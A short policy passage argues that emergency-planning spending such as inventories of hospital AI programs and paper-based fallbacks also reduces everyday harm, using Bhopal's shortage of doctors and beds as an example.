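Some spending on emergency plans would also reduce everyday harm. An inventory of the AI programs that hospitals use would help regulators find biased ones, and a hospital that can work on paper copes better with any power cut or ransomware attack. A simulated meeting of the president's advisers would help much less when an algorithm rejects a patient's claim. Where planners have to choose, improving ordinary services is often the better investment. Long before the leak, Bhopal had too few doctors and hospital beds, and no system for treating large numbers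 of casualties. More doctors and beds would have saved lives every year, and many more on the night of the leak.
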